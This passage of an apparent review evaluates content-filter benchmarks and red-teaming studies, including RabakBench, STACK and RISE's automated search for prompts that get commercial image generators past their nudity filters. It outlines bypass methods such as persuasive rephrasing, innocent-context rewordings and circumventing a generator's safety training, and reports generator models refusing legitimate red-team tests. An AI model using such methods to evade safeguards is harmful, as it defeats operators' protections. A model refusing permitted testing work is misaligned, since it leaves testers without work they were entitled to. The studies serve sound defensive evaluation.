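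Lists and policies make it easier to see which harms a test has left out, because the tester can count the results for each entry. Real messages are the best available standard for realistic wording. The studies don't show which approach finds more errors in a filter, because they differ in generator, target, judge and selection, and their main experiments attacked models without a separate filter. To compare the approaches, researchers would need to use one generator to write the same number of prompts from a policy alone and from the same policy with real messages attached, then screen both sets with one filter. The people labelling the prompts would need to be unaware of which set each came from and, for false claims and technical instructions, able to check the answers.

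## Benchmark studies that run generated prompts against filters

A benchmark for filters is a fixed set of labelled texts. Researchers run several filters on the texts and compare each filter's decisions with the labels. Usually no chatbot is involved, so researchers don't have to work out whether a refusal came from the model or the filter. The scores still depend on how many of the texts are harmful, who labelled them and how readily each filter flags text, and these factors can affect the scores as much as the filters' real abilities do.

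In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) used RabakBench to test 13 filters on Singlish, an English-based creole with elements of Malay, Hokkien and Tamil, and on translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They suspected that filters trained mainly on standard English would miss local insults and flag harmless local expressions.

### From forum posts to a search for errors

RabakBench has 1,341 Singlish items from three sources. The largest group is 553 comments that people posted on local web forums. A language model wrote another 495 items from templates. Chua and colleagues say this step turns comments into queries that suit a chatbot. However, the one template they publish is an instruction to write five new statements that keep a comment's tone and slang but not its message. This is few-shot prompting with a single seed example.

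The other 293 items came from an automated search for filter errors. A generator writes a message that it considers safe or unsafe, and a filter labels it. A second model, the critic, reads the message, the label and the earlier attempts, then suggests what to try next. Chua and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 for this and tested five filters: LionGuard (which specialises in Singaporean text), OpenAI's moderation endpoint, AWS Bedrock Guardrails, Azure AI Content Safety and Llama Guard 3. A human reviewer discarded nonsense and messages that didn't fit local usage.

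This search suits filter testing better than most of the chatbot experiments do, because it targets the filter and the critic's instructions cover both false positives and false negatives. If the generator keeps producing one kind of message, the critic prompts it to switch to the other. As with ToxiGen, the intended labels could be wrong, so Chua and colleagues relabelled everything afterwards.

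### Three models vote on the labels

The labels cover hate, insults, sexual content, self-harm, physical violence and other misconduct, and an item counts as unsafe if it fits any of them. Chua and colleagues wanted language models to do the labelling, so they first had six people fluent in Singlish label 50 examples and tested six models on the same set.

They compared models and people with a procedure called the Alt-Test. It leaves out one person at a time and measures how closely that person's labels match those of the other five, then does the same for the model. The model's score against person *j* is

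ρ_j = (examples on which the model matches the other five at least as well as *j* does) ÷ (examples that *j* labelled)

and its final score is the average over all six people. If a model does at least as well as one labeller on 40 of her 50 examples, it scores 0.8 against her. Ties count in the model's favour, so easy examples on which everyone agrees raise its score.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, and their majority vote decided the label of every item. Their agreement with the human consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.68 and 0.72. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For example, two labellers who agree on 85% of items when chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of 0.70. The models' scores are respectable for a subject on which people disagree, but they seem to rest on the same 50 examples, and many of the 1,341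 items could still be labelled wrongly.

The labelling policy is also very broad. Its examples of misconduct include someone swearing about a long queue, and its examples of sexual content include a remark about explaining how condoms work. An operator running a filter for adults would probably want to allow both.

In one case the policy contradicts the paper's conclusions. Chua and colleagues say that most filters wrongly flag a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the metro tracks as self-harm, while local people recognise it as an expression of frustration. But the instructions for the labelling models include a sentence with that phrase as an example of self-harm. If the models followed their instructions, RabakBench would count filters as correct when they flag the phrase as self-harm.

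### Flagging everything would beat every average

Each filter received an F1 score in each language, which combines its precision and recall. These are the results for seven of the filters:

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7% | 86.6% | 81.6% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5% | 54.2% | 65.9% | 73.8% | 63.6% |
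| WildGuard | 78.9% | 68.8% | 39.0% | 2.3% | 47.3% |
| DuoGuard | 42.3% | 58.2% | 36.2% | 43.5% | 45.0% |
| Perspective | 37.8% | 50.5% | 24.3% | 1.0% | 28.4% |
| AWS Bedrock | 66.5% | 0.6% | 18.5% | 0.6% | 21.5% |

The other averages were 69.5% for Google's Model Armor, 66.2% for Azure, 51.6% for PolyGuard, 51.4% for Llama Guard 3, 51.1% for OpenAI's endpoint and 31.7% for ShieldGemma.

These F1 scores are hard to interpret because 76.6% of the items are unsafe. A filter that flagged every message would catch all of the roughly 1,027 unsafe items and wrongly flag all 314 safe ones. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.766, giving an F1 of about 86.7%. That is higher than every average in the study and just above gpt-oss-safeguard's best score in any language.

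This calculation assumes that F1 treats "unsafe" as the class to detect, and Bedrock's results in Chinese support that. Its category scores are close to zero, so it flagged almost nothing. If "safe" were the class to detect, such a filter would score about 38%, but Chua and colleagues report 0.6%, which corresponds to catching about three of the 1,027 unsafe items.

The 13 filters may still be useful despite these scores. F1 doesn't count harmless text that a filter correctly passes, so over-flagging barely lowers the score when harmless text is scarce. A filter with 75% recall and 95% precision would have an F1 of only 84% but might be well worth running, while one that flags everything makes a product unusable.

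RabakBench's low scores are more informative than its high ones. On this mix of items, an F1 of 82.3% could belong to a filter that catches 70% of the unsafe items and flags no safe ones, or to one that catches 91% and flags every safe one. Perspective's 37.8% in Singlish means that it caught between 23% and 30% of the unsafe items, however many safe ones it flagged. RabakBench therefore gives strong evidence that some filters left most of the labelled harm unflagged. To choose among the best filters, an operator would also need their recall and the share of safe items they flag, which RabakBench doesn't report.

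### Errors or different policies?

The filters enforce different policies, so missing most of the labelled harm doesn't necessarily mean that a filter made mistakes. Chua and colleagues matched each filter's categories to their own as closely as they could, but acknowledge that the matches are imprecise. Llama Guard 3's closest match for insults is its rule on defamation, so its score of only 1.3% on Singlish insults is unsurprising. It scored 68.6% on self-harm. Perspective has no matching category for self-harm or misconduct, and misconduct accounts for the largest share of RabakBench's labels.

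The two best filters had more favourable conditions than the others. gpt-oss-safeguard labels text under a policy that the user supplies, and Chua and colleagues gave it RabakBench's own, so it was the only filter in the test with the same rules as the labellers. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and they counted "controversial" as unsafe. That is a reasonable choice for a cautious operator, but it produces more flags, and wrong flags lower F1 only slightly when three quarters of the items are unsafe.

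gpt-oss-safeguard's result shows that a filter which accepts a written policy can follow an unusual one fairly well without retraining, even in Singlish. The comparison doesn't show that gpt-oss-safeguard would beat Llama Guard at enforcing Llama Guard's policy.

### Slang or translation?

Chua and colleagues compare these results with the filters' earlier scores on standard English test sets. WildGuard averaged 86.1% on those sets but 47.3% on RabakBench, and DuoGuard fell from 74.9% to 45.0%. They take the drops as evidence that success on standard tests doesn't carry over to regional speech.

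Most of WildGuard's drop in F1 comes from translation. It scored 78.9% on Singlish, only seven points below its English average, but 2.3% on Tamil. The seven-point gap is hard to attribute to slang, because F1 depends on the share of harmful items, which differs in the standard English test sets. DuoGuard's results are better evidence that slang lowers scores, since it scored only 42.3% on Singlish, before any translation.

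The Tamil results also suffer from poor translation. GPT-4o mini translated the Singlish items, with up to 20 checked translations in its prompt as examples, and each translation kept the label of the original. People rated 200 translations in each language from 1 to 5. Malay averaged 4.09 and Chinese 3.83, but Tamil averaged only 2.49, compared with 3.30 for a small set of translations chosen by experts. The Tamil average is uncertain because only two people rated those translations. Chua and colleagues note that Singlish slang often has no Tamil equivalent.

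A filter may pass a badly translated prompt because it missed the harmful meaning or because the translation lost it. Qwen3Guard's score of 83.3% suggests that much of the harmful meaning survived, unless the filter was flagging nearly everything. Native speakers would have to relabel the Tamil text to find out. A filter that catches almost nothing in Tamil should still concern an operator in Singapore, but the benchmark can't measure precisely how weak the filter is.

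Real posts don't fully solve the problem of realism either. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) objects that RabakBench mostly reflects people talking to one another, because its prompts come from forums. SEA-SafeguardBench covers seven Southeast Asian languages, and native speakers write or verify its samples. The objection is fair for a filter in front of a chatbot, where users ask for things more often than they insult people. It matters less for forum moderation, and the target described in the search is a classifier for any written content.

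GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has since used RabakBench prompts to test chatbots too. Its *Responsible AI Bench*, last run in August 2026, puts 50 of the prompts to whole models and reports an average refusal rate of 87%. The rate counts safe redirections as refusals and measures what the chatbots do, so it can't be compared with the F1 scores of filters.

### What the automated search added

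RabakBench contains both real forum posts and 293 items produced by a search for errors. Chua and colleagues break down their results by language and category but not by source, so readers can't tell from the published scores whether the filters did worse on the items from the search, or whether forum posts alone would have exposed the same weaknesses with less effort.

The search may also have made the comparison unfair. Its targets included OpenAI's endpoint, Bedrock, Azure and Llama Guard 3, so the set contains messages that the search kept because one of these filters had misclassified them. The search did not select messages this way for the other nine filters in the comparison, though they could share some of the same weaknesses.

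The effect was probably small. If each of the five targets supplied an equal share of the 293 items, about 59 items, or 4% of the set, would be past failures of any one filter. Bedrock had the lowest average, but that was because of its results in the translated languages, which the search didn't use. The other three attacked filters average about 56%, the same as the nine that Chua and colleagues did not attack. This is a rough check, because the filters differ in many other ways.

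### Intervals that are too narrow

Chua and colleagues also report a surprisingly narrow 95% confidence interval for every score. Bedrock's Singlish score of 66.50%, for example, has an interval of 66.42% to 66.58%, or about ±0.08 points. They calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the score on many random samples drawn from the set of items, with repeats allowed. The spread of the results estimates how much the score would vary with a different sample of items.

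With 1,341 items, that spread should be far wider. If Bedrock's precision was around 90%, a standard approximation gives an interval of about ±2.7 points. The published width is close to 2.7 ÷ √1000, so a likely explanation is that Chua and colleagues drew 1,000 samples and reported the uncertainty in their average score. Drawing more samples shrinks that uncertainty without adding any items to the benchmark.

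The 0.6-point gap between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference. The much larger gap between either of them and Perspective would remain under any reasonable confidence interval. Translating the items into three languages adds less evidence than the total of 5,364 texts suggests, because each translation repeats an existing item, including any error in its label.

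*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), a study of similar size, reports a more believable accuracy for Qwen3Guard of 85.3% on 1,445 prompts, with an interval from 83.4% to 87.1%.

### Old prompts and new ones

Young tested ten guard models on both public prompts and new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the models' training data, which would make published benchmark scores misleading.

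The ranges across models are less clear. A diagram in the paper gives 54–91% detection on public prompts and 3–50% on new ones, but a table gives 51–91% and 24–51%. The table leaves out the weakest of the ten models, but omitting it can't explain both differences. The table also gives accuracy rather than detection rates, so its figures include harmless prompts that a model correctly allowed.

About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only ten of the 145 new ones. A guard model that allows almost everything will therefore be right about hundreds of harmless prompts in the public set, but very few in the new one. A filter that flagged everything would appear to improve, from 62% on the public prompts to 93% on the new ones, and would beat every model on the new set.

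Young's overall figures allow an estimate of detection for harmful prompts alone. The estimates for new prompts are ranges because the paper doesn't give the number of correct decisions on the ten harmless ones.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts detected, public | Harmful prompts detected, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
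| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop in accuracy nearly disappears when only harmful prompts are counted, because it detected about a fifth of them in both the public and new sets. Most of ShieldGemma's drop disappears too. But the three strongest models detected far fewer of the new harmful prompts, and the small size of the new set can't explain the difference. Young puts the margin of error for that set at about eight points, while Qwen3Guard's drop is more than 50 points.

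One possible reason is that the guard models had seen the public jailbreaks in training, since some had been circulating since 2022. Another is that the prompts differed in style. Most of the public ones were blunt requests or familiar jailbreaks, while most of the new ones were framed as research, business or customer service. A guard model could fail on the new prompts without having memorised a benchmark. Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination.

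Twenty prompts in the new set could have helped to separate the two explanations, but the table of error rates leaves them out. Ten asked directly for something dangerous, and ten simply told the system to drop its rules. If guard models caught these as often as the public prompts, style would be the better explanation.

A third possibility is that many of the new prompts were not harmful. One published example asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another comes from a bereaved customer who wants a late refund. The chemicals question belongs to a group of ten "boundary cases". Young counts 87.8% of the decisions on this group as harmful prompts wrongly allowed, which is possible only if at least nine of the ten were labelled "refuse". Under most policies, however, it would be sensible for a guard model to allow the chemicals question. The refund request might break a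 shop's rules, but no content-safety policy covers it.

Young reports almost perfect agreement between annotators on the new prompts (kappa = 0.89). This shows that the annotators applied the same standard, but the guard models' developers may not have adopted it.

The new prompts don't test automated generation either. Young describes them as author-created and names no language model as generator, so they appear to be hand-written. Young acknowledges that this could favour styles the writers expected to succeed. For someone generating prompts automatically, the useful part of the study is its warning that scores on a public set may not hold for unfamiliar wording. The size of the drop for clearly harmful prompts is still unknown.

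### When a guard model answers the prompt

Young found that two guard models sometimes responded to a prompt as if they were chatbots instead of labelling it. This happened in 13.6% of the responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model and 11.1% of those from Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Older classifiers could not have failed this way, but guard models are language models, and some prompts apparently divert them from classification. An operator could limit the damage by accepting only recognised labels from the guard model and never showing its raw output to users.

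Such failures also complicate the scoring. Young used a program to find the verdict in each response, and responses it couldn't read seem to count as errors. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and, according to Young's error analysis, allowed 12.5%. The remaining 38% or so are unaccounted for, presumably because the program found no verdict. Whether those prompts would have reached the chatbot depends on what an operator's software does when the filter gives no usable answer.

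Young singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 5B as the model whose performance dropped least on new prompts. A small drop is a poor reason to choose a filter, since a filter that never flags anything has no drop on harmful prompts. Granite Guardian detected about half of the new harmful prompts, more than most of its rivals. But it correctly passed only 65.7% of harmless prompts across the whole test, a weakness that is hard to see in the new set because it has only ten harmless prompts.

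The instructions given to a guard model can change its score as well. Young tested seven versions of the instructions on five models. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, but the smaller ShieldGemma model's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A study that gives every guard model the same unfamiliar instructions could therefore make some of them look much worse than they are.

### Comparing filters at the same cost

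McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) compared filters more fairly in *STACK*. They adjusted each filter's threshold until the system refused 15% of harmless queries, then measured how many harmful requests still succeeded, so a filter couldn't gain an advantage by flagging everything. They say 15% is too high for most products, so the filters should block fewer harmful requests at a practical setting.

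The study mainly examined whether a general-purpose model could do a guard model's job. It gave Gemma 2, a general model from Google, instructions and two worked examples, one harmful and one harmless, each with the correct answer and a reason. The filter's score came from the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's answer. The study used few-shot prompting to build the filter, not to generate the test prompts. ShieldGemma is a good comparison because it was trained from Gemma 2.

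Each filter checked both the requests to a Qwen3 chatbot and the chatbot's answers. The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT, a general set of 313, and ClearHarm, a set of requests for information that could cause severe harm. McKenzie and colleagues tried three published attack methods. The table gives success rates for the method that worked best against most of the filters, which uses a language model to rephrase each request persuasively. A request counted as a success if any of 40 attempts drew an answer that the judge gave the highest harm rating.

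| Filter | StrongREJECT | ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% |
| Gemma 2, few-shot | 12% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% |
| Qwen3, few-shot | 33% | 1% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% |

The prompted Gemma 2, which needed no extra training, let through half as many successful attacks as ShieldGemma on StrongREJECT and none on ClearHarm. But the prompted Qwen3 model did worse than ShieldGemma on StrongREJECT, so prompting did not always beat training.

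The worked examples may also have helped Gemma 2 on this test in particular. The harmful example shows a dangerous request with an academic excuse, and the instructions tell the filter to ignore any purpose the user claims. Persuasive rephrasing often works by supplying such a purpose. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test the filter with unrelated examples or report how much the examples improved results over the instructions alone. An operator who copied the method would still benefit, but might see a smaller advantage against attacks that don't resemble the examples. McKenzie and colleagues also found that the combined safeguards failed a stronger test.

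ShieldGemma ranked very differently across the three studies. It had the third-lowest average on RabakBench, and Young found that it detected only 32% of harmful prompts, but it was the best ready-made guard model in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison. The tasks differ, but the threshold probably explains part of the change. At its default settings in Young's study, ShieldGemma correctly passed 96% of harmless prompts, so it was flagging very little overall. McKenzie and colleagues let it flag more, and it caught much more of the harmful content. Testers who compare filters only at their default settings could reject one that only needed a lower threshold.

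## Tests of deployed systems and reports from practitioners

McKenzie and colleagues could lower ShieldGemma's threshold because they ran the filter themselves. Someone testing a commercial product from outside can't adjust its filter, switch it off or read its scores. The tester sends a prompt and gets back an answer, a refusal or an error.

A refusal or error from a commercial image generator is hard to interpret because any of its layers of protection could have caused it. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) describes three: a prompt filter, the model's own training and an image filter. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Nano Banana is unusable because of the new safety filters*, a user reports that a harmless prompt returned only the code "IMAGE_OTHER". The FLIRT experiments could compare runs with the filter on and off, but an outside tester usually can't. A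 prohibited picture that reaches the user is easier to interpret, because it has got past every layer.

The product can also change between tests. In another thread, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, someone in the lingerie trade writes that Google's image generator had made product photographs for months and then, within days, began rejecting them. Both complaints are unconfirmed, but a tester who ran the same prompts a week apart could easily get different results.

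### How RISE searches

The AI security company White Circle published RISE, an automated search for weaknesses in commercial image generators, as a preprint in September 2026. It mainly targeted OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. The main test was for female nudity, which all three prohibit and which people label more consistently than the other harms in the study.

RISE rewrites a strategy, which is a set of plain-language instructions for turning a scene description into a test prompt, whereas many earlier generators rewrite one prompt at a time. The generator, a public version of Qwen3-32B altered to stop it refusing requests, both revises the strategies and follows them to write the prompts. The tester supplies a definition of the violation and three to five one-sentence scenes, but no examples of successful attacks. Kharlapenko and colleagues avoid such examples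 because companies often block the ones they know about.

RISE sends each prompt to the product three times. A judge scores the images from 0 to 1, and the highest score becomes the prompt's score. A strategy's fitness is the average score of its three best prompts. If three of a strategy's nine prompts score 0.9 and the product blocks the rest, its fitness is 0.9. A strategy whose nine prompts all score 0.5 has a fitness of 0.5, even though its average over all nine prompts is higher than the first strategy's. This rule favours rare successes, which the search depends on when a product blocks nearly everything. In smaller runs on a local system, the success rate was about 2.4% with this rule and 0.92% when fitness was the average over all prompts.

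The search keeps 16 separate groups of strategies and picks which one to revise next within each group by the weight

w(π) = σ(10 · (F(π) − median(F))) · 1 / (1 + n)

where F(π) is the strategy's fitness, n is the number of times RISE has already revised it, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A strategy 0.2 above the median starts with a weight of 0.88, but after three revisions its weight is 0.22. An untried strategy 0.1 below the median has a weight of 0.27, so it is now the likelier choice. From time to time, strategies also move between groups, and a shared summary records what has worked.

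After 2,500 requests to the product, RISE stops changing the five best strategies and applies them in another 1,500 requests, often to new scenes. Searching over strategies seems to help. On the local system, 3.67% of RISE's prompts succeeded, compared with 0.9% when the same search revised prompts directly, though each figure comes from a single run.

### Checking the judge against people

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that was given a written definition of each violation. Members of the research team labelled about 1,300 images as harmless or weak, borderline, or explicit, and only "explicit" counted as a violation. On the DALL·E 3 nudity images, Gemini had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.70. NudeNet, one of FLIRT's two judges, had the same precision but a recall of only 0.08.

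Some earlier methods scored much lower under the new judge. RPG-RT, which trains a generator from hand-written seeds, succeeded against DALL·E 3 with 17 of 33 prompts according to NudeNet, but Gemini found violations in only 3 images from 990 requests. Its prompts also stayed very close to their seeds, and when Kharlapenko and colleagues used simpler seeds, it had no successes. Generating prompts from examples may therefore work less well on a live product than on a research model, because the operator may have seen the same examples.

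The human annotators had little guidance and reached only moderate agreement on nudity (kappa between 0.46 and 0.57). The main set also overrepresented images that Gemini had scored highly. The violations Gemini misses are among the images it scores low, so its recall on ordinary output is probably below 0.70.

### Success rates by product

A prompt succeeds if at least one of its three images is a violation. Because Gemini flagged many images that people did not consider explicit, Kharlapenko and colleagues report a second success rate that counts only violations confirmed by people.

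| Target (nudity) | Search, flagged by judge | Search, confirmed | Frozen strategies, flagged by judge | Frozen strategies, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.8% | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.3% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.1% | 40.1% | not tested | not tested |

Human reviewers rejected nearly half of the DALL·E 3 successes that the judge, Gemini, had flagged in the second stage. They seem to have reviewed only flagged images, so the confirmed rates leave out any violations that Gemini missed.

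The news site Infobae reported that OpenAI's image generators had produced explicit content in 13% of attempts. That figure applies only to DALL·E 3, a model from 2023, and it is the share of prompts that produced at least one explicit image in three tries. The share of images that were explicit could be from 4.4%, if each successful prompt produced one, to 13.3%, if each produced three. The samples are also fairly small. At three requests per prompt, 1,500 requests cover at most 500 prompts, so the GPT-Image-2 result is based on about 16 successes.

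The results for other harms were often higher but less certain. Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied most of the judge's rates by its precision on a labelled sample, which lowered Nano Banana 2's rate for graphic violence from 54.9% to 20.9%. The correction is rough because a prompt with three flagged images counts even if only one of them is a real violation. For self-injury, the estimates were 47.0% for Nano Banana 2, 11.2% for GPT-Image-2 and 0.9% for DALL·E 3, which had been the weakest of the three on nudity. However, a different generator wrote the DALL·E 3 self-injury prompts, so the real differences between the products may be smaller.

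White Circle has a commercial interest in showing that products need outside testing, and its own staff labelled the images. But it chose to count only confirmed violations, which nearly halved its best result, and a company trying to exaggerate would be unlikely to do that. The claim that rival methods fall to almost zero needs more caution, because Kharlapenko and colleagues had to rebuild some of them from published descriptions, and a method rebuilt without its original seeds may perform worse.

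### What happened when only the filter changed

The commercial tests can't show how much protection came from the filters. Kharlapenko and colleagues got better evidence by running an image model, FLUX.2, themselves. They put OpenAI's moderation endpoint around it and lowered the threshold for blocking sexual images from 0.85 to a much stricter 0.05.

They trained a version of Hong and colleagues' novelty-seeking generator at the permissive threshold, using Gemini's scores as the reward. It produced violations in 13.0% of images at that threshold and none at the strict one. Training at the strict threshold also produced none, because the generator had almost no successes to learn from. When they tried to collect training data for another method, they found 51 violations in 1,444 requests at the permissive threshold, but only 3 in 1,550 at the strict one. RISE still succeeded with an average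 of 4.75% of prompts over three runs at the strict threshold, though people did not confirm these results.

Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report how many harmless requests the strict threshold blocked, so an operator can't conclude from their results that a strict threshold is nearly always worthwhile. A filter set to 0.05 for sexual content could well block the lingerie seller's photographs too.

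### Retests of newer models

OpenAI and Google released newer image models after the original tests. White Circle tested these too and found both clearly easier to get past than their predecessors, according to the Swiss news report *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Watson). EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, which repeats figures from another outlet, reports that Google's rate rose from 9.5% to 20.7% and OpenAI's from 3.3% to 7.8%.

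White Circle suggests that more capable models may follow unusual instructions better, or that the companies put capability ahead of safety, but neither explanation has been proved. The search may also have improved, since RISE can start on a new product with strategies it found on an old one. If it did so here, that would explain part of the increase. Watson reports that neither company had replied to questions about the findings from the technology site Ars Technica.

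White Circle plans to follow its September preprint on RISE with a presentation at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in November 2026. It also plans to publish the code, which other researchers will need to repeat the tests.

### Simple rewordings

Automated search may not be necessary to bypass a filter. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini, Qwen 2, Sora and Stable Diffusion v1.4 with rewordings that an ordinary user could write, describing a restricted picture in an innocent-sounding context. They report success rates of up to 74.47%, counting a prompt as successful if at least one of four images got past the safety checks and showed restricted content.

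This figure isn't comparable with RISE's much lower 13.3%. Mustafa and colleagues compared their rewordings with other attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model from 2022. Their best type of rewording averaged 71.5%, and the strongest automated method averaged 86.6%. The highest figure in the study probably comes from the same model. One of the three classifiers in that comparison was Q16. A version of Q16 had a precision of only 0.27 on the DALL·E 3 nudity images in the RISE study, so some of the successes Mustafa and colleagues recorded could be harmless pictures.

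The comparison shows that people without special tools can get much of the benefit of an automated attack on a weakly protected model, but it is weaker evidence about current commercial products. An operator could still use these rewordings as seed examples, since they resemble what a casual user might try.

### From one weakness to a rate

Prompts that already circulate among users can expose weaknesses in live products. MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* carries a BBC report on Mindgard, a British company that sells red teaming. Mindgard slightly altered a widely shared joke prompt, and ChatGPT produced gory and sexualised pictures. The prompt didn't ask for either, so an input filter would have had little to detect. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the prompt also worked on Grok.

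A single prohibited picture is enough to establish that a weakness exists, provided that somebody confirms it and records the product and date. Finding the same weakness in two companies' products makes it less likely to be a quirk of one filter. But Mindgard's reports can't show how often the products fail, because its researchers pursued a prompt they had reason to think would work. Published cases are selective too, since a security company gains little publicity from a product that blocks everything.

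Even a count of many attempts may be weak evidence about ordinary use. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) covers 16 image generators, which the company tested with prompts that had circulated on the social network X. AI or Not sells tools for detecting generated content, so it benefits from alarm about fakes. The 92% in the headline is the share of attempts (69 of 75) that produced an identity document of some quality, not the share of models. Only five models produced documents good enough to deceive a human reviewer.

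The audit's most useful finding for testers is that two products refused to make children's identity documents in their consumer apps but made them through their developer interfaces. Testing only the apps would have missed this.

A run without any successes also supports only a limited conclusion. In the RISE study, about 200 prompts from an older method, SneakyPrompt, produced no confirmed violations on DALL·E 3. If those prompts are representative of SneakyPrompt's output, the method's true success rate is probably below about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). That limit doesn't apply to prompts generated by other methods, as RISE's own results show.

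To estimate how often a filter fails in ordinary use, the operator would have to draw a random sample of real traffic and have people label it, including the messages the filter let through. Outsiders have no access to that traffic.

### What practitioners' tools automate

Many practitioners use ready-made tools instead of building a search like RISE. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes the open-source frameworks PyRIT (from Microsoft), Garak (from NVIDIA) and Promptfoo, which together offer hundreds of ways to transform prompts and score responses. The operator still has to choose and connect the attacks, transformations, scoring methods and datasets.

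In Moonshot, a tool from Singapore, the tester enters a starting prompt and picks one of 13 attack modules, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Red Teaming*. The module produces a set number of variants and sends them to one or more systems. Some modules change characters or spelling, and others replace words, sometimes with Singaporean and Malaysian expressions. A few use a language model to write new toxic text or hold a conversation with the target. The tester can also add templates or earlier parts of the conversation. Moonshot shows each system's replies in a separate chat box and saves the session so the tester can return to it.

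Each module starts from a single prompt rather than a set of few-shot examples. If that prompt covers only one kind of fraud, most of the modules will produce more versions of that fraud. Testers can use the modules to check whether a filter depends on exact spelling or familiar words, but not to find out which harms are missing from the test.

Changing the characters in a harmful prompt can also make it harmless. One module alters a growing share of the letters, up to 95%, to find where a system's protection fails. If a filter passes text so distorted that the model behind it can't understand the request, the filter has made no practical mistake. Testers therefore need to check the model's reply as well as the filter's decision.

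Moonshot can send the same prompt to several systems at once, so an operator could use it to compare a model with and without its filter. If only the unfiltered version gives a harmful answer, the filter has probably helped, although the operator would need to repeat the test because the model's answers vary.

### 674 attacks in about three hours

Some companies now let an AI agent operate the tools. The security company Dreadnode described an agent that takes a goal in plain language, picks and runs the attacks, has a language model judge the replies, and sorts the findings under published security and risk frameworks. One person used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The attacks covered 68 goals involving harmful content or bias, and the language model judged 85% of the attacks successful.

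Help Net Security mentions no filter and names only the model as the target. The 85% result therefore applies only to Llama Scout's own refusals and does not show how many of the prompts or answers a filter would have caught. Llama Scout is also a mid-size open model from April 2025. Kimi 2.5 both wrote the attacks and judged the answers, so an error in its interpretation of a goal could have affected both.

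The case shows that one operator can now run hundreds of tests in an afternoon, but not that the tests cover the risks well. Dreadnode says that a comprehensive assessment takes days, and even a long report can mislead if many of its findings are the judge's mistakes. Help Net Security warns that a dashboard showing 232 critical findings is easy to mistake for security. Somebody still has to decide which findings are real and which matter for the product.

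### Generators that refuse to write tests

Dreadnode used Kimi partly because other models refused to do the work. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the paper's authors, told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes declined legitimate tests because its underlying model treated the operator's goal as harmful. Models with strong safety training were especially likely to refuse tests involving self-harm or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

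A test can be distorted when the generator refuses to write some of the prompts. If it writes hundreds of prompts about insults but refuses to write any about weapons, the overall success rate will mostly reflect insults, even if the operator worries far more about weapons. Testers should therefore report how many prompts the generator refused to write in each category. Mild substitutes are harder to notice than refusals, as the softened text in ToxiGen showed.

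RISE avoids most refusals by using a model altered to comply. On the local system, the choice among models that rarely refuse made only a modest difference, with success rates of 3.67% for the altered Qwen, 3.2–3.3% for two DeepSeek models and 2.8% for Gemma 3. But on DALL·E 3, Qwen's prompts produced too few self-injury and graphic-violence violations, so Kharlapenko and colleagues switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It wrote the prompts only after they had bypassed its safety training.

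Refusals also make older experiments harder to repeat. One image attack in the RISE comparison originally used GPT-4 to rewrite prompts, but GPT-4 now refuses, so the researchers had to substitute another model. A method's success rate can therefore fall because the model generating its prompts has changed, even if the target's filter is the same.

### Telling the developer before publication

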